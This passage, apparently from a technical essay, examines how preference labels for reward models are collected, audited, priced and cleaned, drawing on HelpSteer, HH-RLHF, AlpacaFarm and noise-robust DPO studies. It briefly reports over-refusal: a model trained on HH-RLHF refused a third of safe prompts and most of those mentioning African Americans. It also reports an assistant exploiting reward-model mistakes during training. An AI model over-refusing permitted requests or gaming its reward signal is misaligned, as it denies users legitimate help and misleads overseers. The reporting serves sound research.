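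NVIDIA's protocol includes a good deal of data cleaning, but this cleaning relies on further human judgements instead of a model's output. It only works because the protocol collects several ratings per pair and lets raters mark pairs as invalid, so nobody could apply it to a dataset that records one binary choice per pair.

To test the data, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on several datasets. RM-Bench, the first test in the table, checks whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one even when the incorrect one is longer or more neatly formatted.

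| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, languages other than English | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English (general, science and code) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |

NVIDIA advertises scores of 82.4% and 73.7%, about ten points better than the best published reward models at the time, but they come from two different models, each trained on part of the data. The model trained on all the data beats the one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference by only 1.2 and 0.3 points, even though the new dataset is more than four times as large.

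The last two rows are more relevant to the choice between cleaning and protocols. INF-ORM-Preference and Skywork-Preference were built by selecting and combining good existing datasets, which is close to cleaning, and both NVIDIA datasets did better. This is some evidence for better protocols, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size, and nobody matched their budgets. A better test would keep the pairs fixed and vary only how people label them, as Skywork did when it later compared three relabelling protocols.

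Even a demanding rating protocol can leave a reward model with a bias toward long answers. The English model scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. For the model trained on other languages, the rate fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English model may have learned to favor longer answers from its specialist raters, or the longer answers in its training data may really have been better more often.

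A high score on these tests also doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further, then tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Its score before this training was 62.4. The English reward model raised the score to 87.0 and an older NVIDIA reward model raised it to 80.7, but the model with the best RM-Bench score raised it only to 69.8.

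### Checking raters and paying them

Some raters could judge well but don't make the effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models such a rater as judging a share η of the pairs carefully and choosing at random on the rest. A company would like to distinguish a rater who is always careful (η = 1) from one who chooses at random on a fifth of the pairs (η = 0.8).

The usual way to check a rater is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. This works badly when most pairs are close calls. Suppose 70% of careful people would choose the first answer in each pair, and the expert also has a 70% chance of choosing it. A careful rater will then agree with the expert 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A rater who sometimes flips a coin instead will agree 56.4% of the time. The expert would have to label roughly 10,000 pairs to tell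 these raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of pairs an auditor would have to check per rater on four real datasets, generously assuming that the auditor knows how the whole population would split on every pair. On three of the datasets, a reasonably reliable audit still needed 100 to 500 pairs per rater. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly audit would mean rechecking a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this could hire experts to do the labelling instead, but it would still need a way to check the experts' labels.

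A proposed alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. If a careful rater repeats their choice 95% of the time, a rater who sometimes chooses at random will repeat it 86% of the time, and about 100 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart. This method needs no expert and works on close calls, but it misses any mistake a rater makes consistently.

The company also has to decide how pay depends on the checks. It could pay a single bonus to everyone who passes some threshold, or a little more for every check passed. Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly. With n checked pairs, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the gradual scheme. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to a little under half with the bonus, but to a quarter with the gradual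 scheme. The bonus does worse because raters who are comfortably above the threshold can ease off until they are closer to it. More precise checking helps them judge how far they can ease off, which offsets some of its benefit. These results assume raters who weigh effort against pay exactly, so real raters may respond quite differently.

Hidden test questions, often called *golden questions*, check accuracy instead of consistency. The company mixes in pairs for which it already knows the right answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these pairs should have a clear answer and look like all the others. If the answer is debatable, a wrong choice is little evidence of low effort, and if raters can recognise the test pairs, they can be careful on those alone. The researchers suggest using a reward model to find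 the pairs it is most certain about, then having experts check the selection.

They tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were tests, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both tests right. For half of the people, the tests were golden questions. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

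| Type of test | Accuracy on the other pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other pairs, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Golden questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. With only 45 people in each group and seven other pairs per person, that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. Like the golden questions, the seven other pairs had fairly obvious answers. Golden questions should catch people who aren't reading, but they are less likely to catch an attentive rater who gets subtle pairs wrong.

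### Helping raters with models

Even attentive raters need help judging material that is too hard for them, and a model can provide it by pointing out flaws or finding evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this, but warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

OpenAI had tested written critiques in 2024. It trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, and compared it with the contractors who labelled data for ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors did, and contractors preferred its critiques to their colleagues'. However, Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. In that case it would be cheaper to let the model do the labelling.

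Jain and colleagues looked for cases where people can still improve on an AI's verdicts. Their AI fact-checker searches the web and judges each sentence 50 times, and its confidence is the share of verdicts that agree. Across all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, well ahead of the human majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict on just those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

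They then tested different kinds of help on ten separate groups, averaging about 72 raters each. The help ranged from none to the checker's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences.

| What raters saw | Checker was right | Checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
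| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |

Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict tended to accept the verdict whether or not it was right, so errors from wrong verdicts offset the gains from correct ones. Only the combination of search results and quoted evidence improved accuracy overall.

When a new round of raters used this evidence on the hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unassisted version. The evidence may not account for all of the two-point gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so many of these raters may have had practice that the unassisted group lacked.

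Practice seems to matter a lot. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing them the assistant's evidence no longer helped, and showing them its full output, with the verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. The gain may instead have come from better raters staying. Either way, keeping experienced raters seems to have improved accuracy at least as much as giving them an assistant.

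In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with tasks that included detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

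Overall accuracy hardly changed. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's breakdown. But the raters corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. Panel accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini got wrong. Accuracy rose on the questions the models got right, which offset the loss in the overall average. These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, and the assistants worked without web search, which probably hurt them on factual questions. Still, the pattern closely resembles what Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters a verdict.

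This matters for preference data because a developer can get the model's own opinion cheaply. In the same study, the mistakes of unassisted people and models were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). A person is therefore more likely than a second model to catch a model's error, provided the person hasn't read the model's answer first. NVIDIA's ban on language models makes sense for this reason, even if it makes individual labels somewhat less accurate.

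### The cost of a better protocol

People who prefer cleaning have a fair objection about cost, and each usable pair costs more than the price of a single judgement. HelpSteer2-Preference began with roughly 10,000 tasks, each judged by three to five raters, and ended with 7,118 usable pairs, so NVIDIA paid for between four and seven judgements per usable pair, before any premium for specialists. Running GPT-4o over an existing pair costs about a fifth of a cent.

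Fewer pairs may be enough if the data is good. HelpSteer2 has less than a tenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF, yet it produced a far better reward model in NVIDIA's tests. The developer can also avoid paying for five raters on every pair. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people agreed more on prompts where AI ratings clearly separated the two responses, and suggests assigning fewer raters to those prompts. But pairs where people and models confidently share a mistake would then get the fewest human checks.

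A better protocol does nothing for labels that a company already owns, which is the other objection to it. But old pairs can also have faults that cleaning the labels won't fix. Wang and colleagues criticise HH-RLHF for its simple prompts and for answers that came from a few relatively weak models. A company that wants its assistant to handle harder requests will probably have to buy new comparisons anyway, and it can choose the protocol for those. It can also send any old pairs worth keeping to new raters under the better protocol, though it will then pay for the human judgement a second time.

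## The case for many cheap labels, and the price of an expert

A developer can also accept noisy labels and buy more of them, relying on random mistakes to average out. Bai and colleagues did little filtering of HH-RLHF for roughly this reason, and they also expected diverse data to be very valuable. They assessed the conversations of the busiest workers rather than selecting workers by the accuracy of their labels or by how often they agreed with anyone. Writing was much easier to assess than labels, and they guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge well.

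About 20 crowd workers produced roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average, so one person's quirks could affect thousands of pairs. Bai and colleagues invited American workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, who weren't the cheapest available. The team's spot checks of the general and international workforce found considerably lower quality.

### What a noisy label is worth

Random flips at a rate ε below one half shrink an answer's lead without reversing it. If careful raters would prefer the first answer with probability P, then

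observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

With an error rate of ε = 0.25, a true share of 55% becomes an observed share of 52.5%. Mistakes hardly change the standard error, which is about 1/(2√N) for N labels when the share is near one half. Getting an observed share two standard errors above one half therefore takes about 400 clean labels or 1,600 noisy ones. In general, N noisy labels on close pairs carry about as much information as N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. The noisy labels needn't all be on the same pair, since a reward model can combine evidence from many pairs that share some feature.

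This gives a price for expertise. An expert who mislabels 5% of pairs provides 0.81 of a clean label, and a crowd worker who mislabels 25% provides 0.25, so the expert is worth up to 3.24 times the crowd's price. The limit depends heavily on how bad the crowd is:

| Crowd's error rate | Value of one crowd label, in clean labels | Crowd labels worth one expert label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.3 |
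| 20% | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 20 |

Under strong assumptions, a developer can estimate the crowd's error rate from agreement. If two raters make independent mistakes at the same rate ε, they agree with probability A = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), so 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)². Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 25% and make each label worth 0.26 of a clean one. If the researchers were always right, the workers' error rate would be 37% and each of their labels would be worth only 0.07 of a clean one. Shared mistakes would make the true error rate higher than this estimate, and differences in taste would make it lower.

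The (1 − 2ε)² rule holds for close pairs. The general version uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. If Q is the observed share, one label's information about the gap between the two scores is

(1 − 2ε)² [P(1 − P)]² / [Q(1 − Q)].

One expert label is worth 5.7 crowd labels when P is 0.9 and 11 when P is 0.99. Careful raters almost never choose the worse answer in such pairs, so even a few wrong labels make the gap between the two answers look much smaller than it is.

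Clear-cut pairs are less informative, though. For clean labels, the formula reduces to P(1 − P), which is largest at a tie. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used this quantity to choose which of 100 simulated items to compare next. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing, the usual approach, needed more than 17,500 to do better. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing informative pairs than by buying more labels or better ones. But real raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, which would reduce the saving.

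For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare answers to 10,000 instructions, or 30 cents a pair. At the median wage of $21 an hour, that pays for about 51 seconds of work. By the 3.24 rule, an expert label would be worth up to 97 cents. An expert who worked at the same speed could earn $68 an hour, but one who spent five minutes on each pair would have to accept less than $12 an hour. The expert's time can therefore matter more than the expert's wage, and slow, careful checking is hard to justify under the rule unless the crowd's error rate is well above 25%.

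### Three votes or three new pairs

With three more crowd labels to spend, a developer can put them all on one pair and take the majority, or label three new pairs once each. At ε = 0.25, the majority is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

With an error rate of 0.16, the voted label is worth 0.47 of a clean one. Three new pairs with one label each are worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 of a clean label, so it is better to label new pairs if the pairs themselves cost nothing to make.

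Taking the majority also throws away information. A unanimous vote is right 96% of the time and a two-to-one vote only 75%. A model that learns from the split gets the equivalent of 0.52 of a clean label, compared with 0.47 from the majority alone. Coyne argues that whether to use the majority or the split should depend on what the raters are for. A majority verdict may be enough on a factual question, where several independent judgements are more likely to be right than one. If the aim is to record a community's standards, the developer wants to know how the raters split.

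Buying three votes per pair is better than buying one when making a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it once. Language models generate answers cheaply, but prompts can be expensive. Anthropic's workers, for example, wrote a message before each comparison, so a new pair took more of their time than relabelling an old one would have. Expensive pairs also justify paying more for an expert. If making a pair costs as much as one crowd label, an expert label is worth up to 5.5 times the price of a crowd label, instead of 3.24 times.

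Collecting several votes per pair can also be better than labelling new pairs when the pairs are clear-cut, but only if the raters are fairly good. If the expected answer is right in 99% of similar pairs and raters make mistakes on 10%, one pair with three votes carries about a quarter more information than three pairs with one vote each. At an error rate of 25%, labelling new pairs is still better, however clear-cut they are.

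Voting makes more sense when each label has to be right, as in a set of gold labels. It then takes a majority vote of nine crowd workers to match one expert's accuracy of 95%. Adding two crowd workers' votes to the expert's lowers accuracy to 92%, because the two sometimes outvote the expert when the expert is right.

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared repeated and single labelling on 12 classification datasets. They hid the true labels, simulated raters who were right with a fixed probability, and trained decision trees on the simulated labels. In one comparison, an example cost three times as much as a label and raters were right only 60% of the time. Five votes per example beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. This fits the arithmetic above, in which five votes provide about 1.7 times as much information for the same money.

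The results were less predictable when new examples were free. On a dataset about mushrooms, with raters who were right 80% of the time, labelling new examples worked better than adding votes to an initial 50 examples. With raters who were right 60% of the time, adding votes to an initial 100 examples worked better, even after the other strategy had collected thousands. The (1 − 2ε)² rule predicts the opposite, since 5,000 labels at that error rate are worth about 200 clean ones. The rule assumes a learner that averages over mistakes, but a decision tree can fit a wrong label as if it were a real exception. A language model trained many times on the same pairs might do the same. Bai and colleagues typically trained their preference models for only one pass over the data, which should limit the problem.

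### Mistakes that the whole crowd makes

Sheng and colleagues expected real raters' errors to be correlated, but their simulation left this out. Suppose all raters make the same mistake on a share q of pairs. However many vote, the majority can't be right on more than 1 − q of pairs. The table compares two crowds whose members are each right 75% of the time. In the second crowd, everyone mislabels the same 15% of pairs, and the remaining mistakes are independent.

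| Votes per pair | All mistakes independent | 15% of pairs mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| 9 | 95% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

The two crowds look identical with one label per pair and nearly identical with three. With nine, the second crowd has almost reached its limit. No number of its labels can replace an expert who doesn't share the 15%, so the 3.24 ratio no longer applies.

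Such mistakes can be common. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. In this simple model, that would imply that every rater was wrong on about 19% of the sentences, which would account for most of the raters' mistakes. The 19% is only a rough estimate because real difficulty varies more gradually than the model allows.

### How much random noise hurts a trained model

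In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added errors to preference data for two tasks and measured how often the trained model's answers won. At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above one half at 45% noise, but fell below it when the labels were completely random.

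This is roughly what the (1 − 2ε)² rule predicts if each doubling of the data adds about the same accuracy, as Bai and colleagues found with their preference models. The accuracy lost to noise then depends on how many times the noise halves the effective size of the dataset. Going from no noise to 10% is equivalent to about two thirds of a halving. Going from 30% to 40% is equivalent to two halvings, and going from 40% to 45% to two more. A crowd with 20% errors may therefore be a bargain, while one with 40% errors is probably a waste of money at any normal price.

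The *AlpacaFarm* experiments show that noise can do a lot of harm when the dataset is small. Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated raters from language models and flipped a quarter of their labels at random. They call this noise unbiased because it doesn't change which answer is better on average. But by the rule, 10,000 such labels are only about as useful as 2,500 clean ones. They trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning on labels from different sources, and people then compared the resulting models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

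| Source of training labels | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| Simulated pool with 25% flips | 43% |

Training on the noisy pool brought no net improvement. As training raised the reward model's scores, the answers improved for a while and then got worse, because the assistant was exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The pool also mixed labels from 13 raters, so the random flips may not explain the whole loss. In another test, the same decline seemed to appear with random flips alone, though it was strongest when flips and mixed raters were combined.

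The crowdworkers' result is better evidence for buying noisy human labels. A crowdworker disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for GPT-4's repeated verdicts. The crowdworkers' labels still produced the better assistant, so GPT-4's consistency did not make up for whatever it got wrong about people's preferences. However, crowdworkers also judged the results, which favours a model that has learned their tastes, including their liking for long answers. The workers had also been screened, and only 16 of the initial 34 agreed with the researchers often enough to take part.

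### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

If a developer knows the error rate, it can correct the training loss instead of the data. Let s be the model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let ℓ(s) = −log σ(s) be the usual loss. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(s) − εℓ(−s)] / (1 − 2ε).

Training applies this formula to the labels as they stand. A correct label contributes the formula evaluated at s, and a flipped label contributes it evaluated at −s. Averaging the two with weights 1 − ε and ε cancels the ℓ(−s) terms and leaves only ℓ(s), so the expected loss is the same as with clean labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed the DPO version, rDPO, and reported significantly better win rates than with ordinary DPO. A simpler method, cDPO, minimises (1 − ε)ℓ(s) + εℓ(−s), which stops pushing the scores apart once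 the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 1 − ε.

Both methods assume that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop this assumption in a method called FA-DPO. If p is the model's probability for the labelled answer, the loss for each pair is

−log[(1 − εₓ)p + εₓ(1 − p)],

where εₓ is that pair's own flip probability. A small second model estimates it from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are to the language model, and how far apart their scores are. Training alternates between this model and the assistant.

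The losses differ in how hard each label pushes on the scores. Take a model that already puts the better answer two points ahead, with ε = 0.25 for every pair:

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| rDPO | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| FA-DPO | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Under rDPO and FA-DPO, a wrong label pushes the model only 2.2 times as hard as a correct one, instead of about seven times. The negative value for cDPO means the model is already more confident than the method allows, so training pulls the scores back together. If FA-DPO estimates a flip probability above one half, it trains toward the opposite of the label, in effect a soft version of flipping it.

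A corrected loss removes the average effect of random flips, but it can't restore the information they destroyed. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the random variation in the data, and at ε = 0.4 a developer still needs about 25 times as many labels as with clean data. The developer also has to know ε, and estimating it takes either gold labels or assumptions like those behind the agreement formula.

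Xu and colleagues tested the methods by flipping labels in UltraFeedback. Whether they flipped a label depended on features of the pair and was strongly related to answer length. The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
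| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

At a 40% flip rate, rDPO did worse than making no correction, probably because it assumed the flips were random and so magnified a systematic pattern. FA-DPO's performance hardly dropped, but the researchers had generated the flips with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect them, so the test was unusually favourable to it. Real raters' mistakes might depend on whether a claim is true, which is hard to judge from a response's length and predictability.

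The column with no added flips is closer to ordinary use. FA-DPO ranked pairs more accurately there, but its answers beat the starting model's in 66.9% of comparisons, about the same as ordinary DPO's 67.0%. The method also needs a reasonably good model to start with, because otherwise it can't distinguish a biased label from a real preference. The proof that its flip estimates converge assumes that the model already predicts true preferences accurately. In one setting with 20% flips on another dataset, training the flip estimator first raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

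### Free labels and expensive ones

The cheapest human labels come from a chatbot's own users, who sometimes see two answers and click on the better one. They know what they wanted, and they may understand the subject better than a hired rater would. But some click carelessly, and the company can't easily give them golden questions or repeat a pair.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find careless users without checking their labels. The company gets the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will choose it closer to 50% of the time. If a user's attentiveness is η, their chance of choosing the first answer is ½ + η(P − ½). This is the random-flip formula with η in place of 1 − 2ε, so each of the user's labels is worth η² of a clean label.

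In one simulation, a fifth of the users had η = 0.2 and the rest had η = 0.98. Under the η² rule, the careless fifth supplied only about 1% of the information, so a company would lose very little of it by dropping them. Cai and Li removed the 20% of users who looked least attentive and trained with DPO on the rest. The win rate over the original model rose by one to six points across four set-ups. Removing too many users made the results worse, and the best cut-off was stricter when more users were careless.

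The method can't detect attentiveness when the two models are equally good, and in that case filtering didn't raise the win rate. It could also misclassify an attentive user with unusual needs as careless if the weaker model suited them better. All the users were simulated, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen.

The clearest way to test whether experts are worth their price would be to have experts and a crowd label preference pairs on equal budgets, then train a model on each set. Comparisons between whole datasets are less direct, but they suggest that more labels alone are not enough. HelpSteer2, for example, did better than the much larger HH-RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, beat the best earlier open reward model, which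 was almost nine times its size. Each human-labelled pair cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents, about the same as *AlpacaFarm*'s crowd labels, but the researchers did some of the labelling themselves without pay, so another company might pay more.

Cheap human labels also have to compete with cheap model labels. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies for the claim that reward models often outperform non-expert raters already, so only the best human labels can improve them further. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that crowdworkers cost about 14 pence for each sentiment label, which is a simpler task than comparing two long answers. It puts the cost of a self-hosted language model at no more than a quarter of a US cent per example, though an expensive commercial model could cost about 36 cents. For most developers, a model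 would now be the cheaper source of labels. But however many labels one model produces, they all come from a single rater, so any mistake it makes consistently will recur throughout the dataset.

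## Which labelling errors can be repaired afterwards

Whether cleaning can replace a better protocol depends first on what went wrong when the rater chose. After a misclick, the right answer is still in the dataset, and swapping the two answers fixes the pair. If both answers were bad, or the rater lacked a fact, the dataset doesn't contain what's needed to fix the pair. Cleaning therefore works best for slips such as misclicks, and the other errors are the main reason to improve the protocol.

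### An audit of HH-RLHF

Yeh and colleagues ran the eight reward models that had all rejected the label on the dog question over the whole of HH-RLHF. All eight rejected the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven rejected it on a further 18.7%. Five of the models had HH-RLHF in their own training data. If a model was trained on a label and still rejects it, the label is more likely to be a rater's slip. But such a model may also have learned the raters' habits, and it will tend to approve labels that reflect them.

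Three annotators rated 160 pairs again and gave reasons, because the models' votes don't show why a label is doubtful. They could also answer that both responses were good or both bad. The pairs came from four levels of model agreement in the helpfulness and harmlessness data, with an average of 20 for each combination. Where no model had supported the original label, the annotators mostly found the rejected response more appropriate, which is evidence that unanimous votes against a label find mistakes.

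Yeh and colleagues used the annotators' reasons to identify six sources of unreliability. The table gives the main shares for two subsets of the sample, and the repair each source seems to call for.

| Source | Pairs on which annotators disagreed | Pairs they agreed were both bad | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's mistake | | | Flipping the label |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | | Knowledge of the user |
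| Different criteria | 29% | 25% | A decision on policy |
| Different thresholds | 37% | | A decision on policy |
| Harmful advice in both answers | | 39% | Removal or new answers |
| False or irrelevant content in both | | 36% | Removal or new answers |

These shares don't describe the dataset as a whole, and they are imprecise. Even if all 160 pairs had been in the first subset, each figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the order of the top three could easily be different. Some of the classifications are also debatable. In one supposed mistake, a user asks how to organise a funeral for a friend's relative. The rejected answer suggests asking the friend first, which is more tactful, but the chosen one answers the question by suggesting contacting a funeral provider.

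In the sample, 64% of plain mistakes were in pairs whose label no model supported. The share in the full dataset is probably lower, because these pairs make up only 7.1% of the dataset and probably a much larger part of the sample. Suppose the sample drew equally on the four levels of agreement, and all the other mistakes were in the group that makes up 18.7% of the dataset. Scaled to the dataset, the mistakes would then split between the two groups in a ratio of 4.5 (0.64 × 7.1) to 6.7 (0.36 × 18.7). Flipping only the labels that no model supported would therefore fix about 40% of the mistakes.

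### Does it help to treat each source differently?

Yeh and colleagues based a cleaning rule on their diagnosis. They flipped the labels that no model supported. In the harmlessness data, they removed pairs whose label was supported by one to three models, because "both are bad" verdicts were most common among those pairs. They kept everything else, including the subjective pairs. They then trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO and used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers to 100 test prompts with those of a model trained on the original data.

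The model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77% of the prompts. The test used so few prompts that the margin of error is about eight points. Two equally good models would also reach 77% if they tied on 54% of prompts. Repeating the test with three other training algorithms gave win-or-tie rates of 71% to 73%.

A separate reward model also graded the answers to the full test set. The average reward rose from 5.30 with the original data to 7.32 with the cleaned data, but flipping every label that had at most three supporters did slightly better, at 7.40. Treating each source differently was therefore not necessary for the gain, at least by this measure. The measure may also miss some of the benefit. Yeh and colleagues kept the subjective pairs to preserve a variety of preferences, and an average reward can't show whether they succeeded. (In PrefCleanBench, which covered more datasets,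 removal usually did better than flipping.)

### When both answers are bad

A label can be correct and still make a bad training example. Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, in which the "chosen" response is the one that workers judged less harmful. The researchers read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 chosen responses and sorted them into three groups:

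- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused to engage or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model had misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

Each conversation had only one reader, and the readers were the researchers themselves, so the exact shares are uncertain. But borderline cases can't explain the problem, which is far too large. Flipping the label on a harmful pair would teach the model to prefer the worse response. Removing every pair whose chosen response is unacceptable would leave about 5,000 of the 42,000 pairs.

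The researchers then trained three small models on the dataset. GPT-2 large refused almost nothing when trained on the helpfulness data alone, but when trained on the full dataset it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its responses, up from 0.1%, often in sentences such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent gain in safety may be confusion that the model learned from the failed responses.

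Refusals also depended on whom a prompt mentioned. In a set of safe prompts about different groups, the same model refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, and a model can learn to associate the words themselves with danger even if every label is correct.

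To test this explanation, the researchers removed all pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms. GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. For another model, Pythia, refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. Deleting pairs can weaken a false association, but a developer would still have to collect or generate the ordinary, friendly conversations about these groups that the dataset lacks.

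### Missing facts and unclear criteria

An error that a rater made for lack of a fact can often be repaired, because the prompt and both answers are still available. Someone can open the link, run the code or look up the date years later. The repair requires a proper check, which the original protocol should have included.

Facts about the user are much harder to recover. In one of the audit's subjective pairs, a user wants more things to do in San Diego. One answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping and craft beer. New annotators can only guess which the user would prefer. The original worker wrote the prompt and may have had a real preference, so the old label could be better evidence than three careful new ones, and relabelling such pairs could make the data worse.

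When the criterion was unclear, the developer has to decide what it wanted before anyone can repair the label. Another user in the audit describes a laundry routine and wants cleaner clothes. The chosen answer asks questions about stains and water temperature, while the rejected one gives general advice. Which is better depends on whether the assistant should ask or answer first. The developer can decide that afterwards and have people or a model apply the decision to similar pairs. This is cheaper than collecting new data, but the developer still has to write the instructions that the first raters never had.

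Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to encourage variety. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the resulting prompts ranged from violent crime to what someone would write in alphabet soup, all with equal weight in training. A later policy could exclude the mild prompts or give them less weight, but only if someone rates the severity of each prompt, which the original workers did not do.

### When disagreement is not an error

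Cleaning methods usually treat a label that most other judges reject as a probable mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of rater disagreement in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the response, which contradicts the usual assumption that they are simple noise. Standard reward models and model judges failed to account for these disagreements.

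Some disagreement between raters is stable and some is random. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of work on annotator disagreement, uses this distinction to decide what a model can learn. If one group of raters regularly finds a certain kind of joke insulting, a model can learn to predict that, but it can't learn to predict misclicks. To distinguish the two, a developer needs many labels from each rater and a record of who gave which label, so it can't be done with a dataset that has only one anonymous choice per pair.

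Even if four raters consistently find an answer harmless and one consistently finds it harmful, the difference may or may not be an error. According to Coyne, this depends on what the raters are for.

Cleaning works well when raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, because the designers can look at the answer and overrule either side of a disagreement. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project largely used raters this way. Its researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

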